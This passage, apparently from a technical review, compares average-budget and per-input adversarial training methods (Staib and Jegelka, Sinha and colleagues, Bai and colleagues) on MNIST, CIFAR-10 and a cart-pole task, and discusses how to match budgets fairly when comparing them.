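Dividing a budget optimally among 60,000 images before every network update would be far too slow. Staib and Jegelka instead store a radius for each image, starting at $\varepsilon$, and adjust the radii one batch at a time. For each batch, the attacker may redistribute the budget set by the batch's stored radii. The algorithm then saves the new radii and updates the network on the attacked images. If two images both have a radius of 0.1 and their gradient norms are 3 and 4, a one-step attack at order 2 changes the radii to 0.085 and 0.113.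 The squares still add up to 0.02, so the whole data set stays within its budget.

This saves a lot of work, but budget can move between two images only through the batches they appear in, and each stored radius was computed with an earlier version of the network. Training with small batches was less stable and gave poor accuracy even on unperturbed images. Stability improved considerably as the batch size rose from 128 to 1,024.

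Staib and Jegelka trained a small convolutional network on MNIST in six ways. They attacked the test images with an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, using 15 steps and a range of max-norm radii. Ordinary training did worst. Their one-step average-budget method did about as well as the penalised training of Sinha and colleagues. A version with several attack steps per batch did better, roughly matching one-step per-input training. Iterated per-input training did best.

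They suggest two possible reasons. Their algorithms may not have found the optimum, or minimising loss against the stronger attacker may raise the loss under per-input attack. The second would happen even with perfect optimisation, as classifier F shows. The winning network had also been trained on the type of attack used in the test. That can't be the whole explanation, because iterated per-input training in the max norm also did best when they tested with Euclidean-norm attacks.

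The result for penalised training is hard to interpret because that network used a different optimiser and different activation functions from the others, and was the only one trained with Euclidean distances. Staib and Jegelka tried nine penalty weights and kept the best, 0.001, whereas Sinha and colleagues had used about 0.37 on MNIST. If both groups scaled the pixels the same way, the lower weight allows much longer moves, and the inner problem is then unlikely to be concave. The experiment therefore probably tested the method outside the range where its guarantees hold.

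Staib and Jegelka also varied the order of the average. As the order increased from 2 to 3, 4 and 7, the one-step average-budget method came closer to one-step per-input training. This is consistent with the limit at $p=\infty$, but it doesn't show which of the two reasons is right, because a higher order both brings the objective closer to the per-input one and leaves the algorithm less room for error when it divides the budget.

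### Budgets matched to a price

Sinha and colleagues found the opposite ranking on MNIST. They compared their penalised training with three per-input methods: the one-step attack, its iterated version and PGD. They matched the Euclidean radius of these methods to the realised radius $\sqrt{\hat\rho}$ of their own network. The iterative methods all used 15 steps. Every network classified at least 99% of the unperturbed test digits correctly. Under both Euclidean and max-norm PGD attacks, all the adversarially trained networks did better than the ordinary one, and the penalised network did best.

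At the matched radius, exact per-input training would have achieved a training loss under per-input attack at least as low as that of the penalised network, so the penalised network's advantage must have another source. The matching rule is one candidate. By the earlier two-sided bound, the penalised attacker does at least as much damage as a per-input attacker with radius $\sqrt{\hat\rho}$, the radius used to train the competitors. The rule also sets that radius from the budget realised at the end of training. If the network's gradients were steeper earlier in training, the same penalty would have produced longer moves, while the competitors' radius stayed fixed.

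Better optimisation is another possible explanation. At this penalty, the inner problem was strongly concave for nearly all the training images, so gradient ascent could get close to the true maximum. The competing methods had no such guarantee. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and training with PGD at several larger radii would have helped to distinguish them.

A smaller experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows the effect in two dimensions. One class fills a disc and the other surrounds it, with an empty band between them. Because 70% of the points lie in the disc, a distributional attacker gains more by pushing the inner points outwards, so a robust boundary should lie towards the outside of the band. Penalised training moved the boundary farther out than ordinary training did, and farther than one-step per-input training at the matched radius. The boundary also had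 the symmetry of the data with smooth activations, but some asymmetry remained with ReLUs, even though the attacker was the same. Penalised training was compared with only one other adversarial training method, the one-step method, so the difference between the two may reflect a more accurate attack as much as a different budget.

When Sinha and colleagues halved the penalty on perturbations on MNIST, the inner problem was no longer strongly concave for more than 10% of the training images, and the differences between the methods became less clear. They also trained networks with a range of penalties and tested them all against the same attacker, whose own penalty was fixed. Each further reduction in the training penalty lowered the test error by less.

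### When the norms differ

Per-input training usually measures distance in the max norm, so Sinha and colleagues ran a second comparison, between the penalised network and networks trained that way. They set the max-norm networks' training radius to the mean max-norm length of the penalised network's Euclidean perturbations. With small training budgets, the penalised network matched the others. With large budgets, it did better on unperturbed images and under small attacks in both norms, but worse under large attacks, especially in the max norm.

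The matching rule could produce this pattern by itself. A Euclidean attacker tends to concentrate on a few influential pixels. If it changes four pixels by 0.5 each, the perturbation has Euclidean length 1 and max-norm length 0.5. But an attacker with a max-norm radius of 0.5 can change every pixel by that amount, which is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey square. The competitors would then be training against a far more destructive attacker, which should lower their accuracy on clean images and raise it under large attacks.

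*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) objects that the threat model of Sinha and colleagues is weaker than that of Mądry and colleagues and covers only imperceptibly small perturbations, which Sinha and colleagues did not define well. Their threat model is indeed weaker in its choice of norm and the size of its perturbations. A max-norm radius of 0.3 allows a 784-pixel image to change by a Euclidean length of up to 8.4, while the average MNIST image has a length of only 9.2. But the average budget does not make the threat model weaker, since with the same norm and radius an average-budget attacker is stronger than a per-input one.

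Sinha and colleagues accept the restriction to small perturbations. A large budget corresponds to a low penalty, at which gradient ascent may miss the worst attack, so they describe their method as one more heuristic in that case. They defend the Euclidean norm by arguing that, in most settings, it is reasonable to guard against a weaker attacker who perturbs the influential features more. They also doubt that max-norm defences provide much reassurance against large perturbations, because a large max-norm attack can make an image unrecognisable to people.

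Sinha and colleagues also trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart, with an attacker that perturbs the next state under a fixed penalty. The states the agent meets depend on its own behaviour, so the realised budget changes as the agent learns. They concluded that no corresponding fixed radius was well defined, so they compared the robust agent only with one trained normally. Both balanced the original pole for almost all of the 400 steps allowed. With a heavier pole, the robust agent lasted 334 steps on average and the ordinary one 150. With a shorter pole, the figures were 400 and 245. These results show a benefit over ordinary training, but not how a per-input method would have done.

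### Fine-tuning networks that already resist per-input attacks

The MNIST experiments used small networks trained from scratch. For larger networks, one can start from a successful per-input method and change only the attacker. One such method, TRADES, minimises the cross-entropy on clean images plus a penalty for changing the prediction when an image is attacked. In 2025, Bai and colleagues replaced the attacker in TRADES with one that has an average budget of order 2.

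An order-2 attack needs the root mean square gradient norm $G$, which changes with every update of the network. Bai and colleagues estimate it from a random tenth of the training images and give each batch a radius of

$$\varepsilon_B=\varepsilon\,\frac{G_B}{G},$$

where $G_B$ is the same quantity for the batch. A batch that is twice as sensitive as the data set as a whole gets twice the radius. This is the radius that the first-order formula would assign to the batch, and if the network stayed fixed, the batches together would use exactly the intended budget.

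They describe the batch version as slightly less effective than the full attack, but their figures show that this depends on the network. On two of the five networks they tested, the batch version added only about half as much damage beyond a per-input attack as the full attack did. On another it added about three quarters as much, and on the other two over 90%.

The five networks come from RobustBench and had all been trained to resist per-input attacks on CIFAR-10. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned each for up to 20 epochs (passes through the data) on 40,000 of the original training images. They either reset the last layer and trained only that, or added a little noise to all the weights and trained the whole network. They used the remaining 10,000 images to choose the epoch at which the network best resisted the order-2 attack. The table shows test accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning,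 with a max-norm radius of 8/255 for both attackers.

| Original training | Clean images | Per-input attack | Average budget, $p=2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 only | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| Newer method, CIFAR-10 only | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| With external photographs | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| With 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
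| With 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

Accuracy under the average-budget attack rose for all five networks, by 5.4 percentage points on average. Accuracy on clean images fell for all five, by 2.0 points on average. Under the per-input attack, accuracy rose for two networks and fell for three (the last three rows). The abstract says the method maintains the original robustness to per-input attacks, which overstates the results for those three.

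Bai and colleagues attribute the losses to the data, because those three networks had learned from large additional data sets and fine-tuning used only the original images. This is plausible, so the losses may have nothing to do with the type of budget. The gains in the first two rows are equally ambiguous, since any further robust training with a carefully chosen stopping point might have produced them. Isolating the effect of the average budget would require fine-tuning the same networks in the same way against per-input attacks, but the published tables compare each network only with its own earlier version.

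The results also depend on the training settings. Retraining only the last layer of the TRADES network lowered accuracy under both attacks at all four settings tried. Retraining the whole network worked well for TRADES, but with a high learning rate it reduced the clean accuracy of one of the networks trained with synthetic images to 58%. The table gives the best result for each network. The 1.15-point gain for the network trained with external photographs is the best of eight settings and could partly be luck.

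Both test attacks were 20-step PGD, and the average-budget one used the same rectified loss as the training attack. The search by Le and colleagues, described earlier, is much stronger at order 2. It is an open question whether the gains would hold against that search, because a network can learn to resist one search method even if its nearest errors are no farther away.

### The cost in clean performance

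Robust training usually raises the loss on unperturbed data (the clean loss). Linear regression shows how the type of budget affects this increase. Let $x$ follow a standard normal distribution, and let $y$ equal $2x$ plus standard normal noise. A model that predicts $\beta x$ has a clean loss of $1+(2-\beta)^2$, which is lowest at $\beta=2$. Shrinking $\beta$ from 2 towards 0 makes attacks less effective but raises the clean loss.

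From the earlier formula for $V_2$, training against the order-2 attacker minimises

$$\sqrt{1+(2-\beta)^2}+\varepsilon\beta .$$

For radii below about 0.89, the resulting model has a clean loss of $1/(1-\varepsilon^2)$. A small radius raises the loss only slightly, to 1.01 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, but it reaches 1.33 at 0.5 and 2.78 at 0.8. From about 0.89 onwards, the best coefficient is zero and the clean loss is 5.

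The next table compares this training with per-input training at the same radius of 0.5. The attack columns give exact worst-case losses.

| Training | $\beta$ | No attack | Per-input, 0.5 | Per-input, 1 | Order 2, 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 | 3.596 | 8.19 | 4 |
| Per-input, 0.5 | 1.459 | 1.293 | 3.148 | 6.07 | 3.484 |
| Order 2, 0.5 | 1.423 | 1.333 | 3.150 | 5.98 | 3.482 |

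Each trained model is the best against its own attacker. The per-input model is also better on clean data, and the order-2 model is better against a per-input attack of radius 1. But per-input training at a radius of 0.525 gives exactly the same model as order-2 training at 0.5, so the two methods would tie if we matched them by clean loss instead of radius. Someone who tested only at radius 1 might miss this and conclude that average-budget training is the better method.

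The tie occurs because the data are jointly normal. The residuals of every linear model are then normal, so their mean absolute value is always the same fraction of their root mean square. As a result, both worst-case losses depend only on the clean loss and the size of the coefficients, and rise with each. Both training methods therefore choose models from the same trade-off curve between these two quantities. The average-budget attacker is stronger at a given radius, so training against it chooses a model with slightly smaller coefficients.

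The methods can have different trade-off curves when models differ in how their sensitivity is spread across inputs. The earlier models with gradient norms of 1, 1, 1 and 9 and of 3, 3, 3 and 3.5 had the same clean loss, but each did better than the other against one of the two attackers. Classifiers E and F are a more extreme case. Neither makes errors on clean data, so matching by clean accuracy would not remove the difference. An average budget penalises a model for having a few very sensitive inputs, and increasing a per-input radius does not reliably reproduce that penalty.

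### Choosing a match

Matching by radius is appropriate when the attacker's limit is known. If that limit is 8/255 per input, the relevant test is a per-input attack at that radius, and the chain of inequalities gives a reason to train against that attack directly. Equal radii are a poor match for testing whether average budgets make a better training method, because the average-budget attacker is stronger. Matching by realised budget has the same problem, and it also makes the competitors' radius depend on how the penalised network turned out.

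Matching by clean accuracy removes the advantage that a method gets simply from training against a stronger attacker. It requires training each method at several radii, which takes a lot of computation for large networks, and then comparing models with similar clean accuracy under the same attacks. Matching is less informative on MNIST, where all of Sinha and colleagues' networks had clean accuracies of at least 99% and small differences are hard to measure.

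The fine-tuning results depend on the chosen point on the trade-off. For the network trained on synthetic images for 200 epochs, Bai and colleagues also report a run with a lower learning rate. Its accuracy under the order-2 attack was 57.46%, about half a point below the result in the table, but its accuracy was 2.3 points higher on clean images (91.14%) and 1.6 points higher under the per-input attack (70.26%). They chose the run in the table for its accuracy under the order-2 attack alone, although it lost more accuracy on the other two measures.

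A user who cares about both attackers could train against both. Bai and colleagues give a loss function with one weight for the average-budget attack and another for the per-input attack, and suggest that training with it from scratch might avoid the drop in performance under per-input attack. They leave this for future work because it would need much more computation and a careful choice of the two weights.
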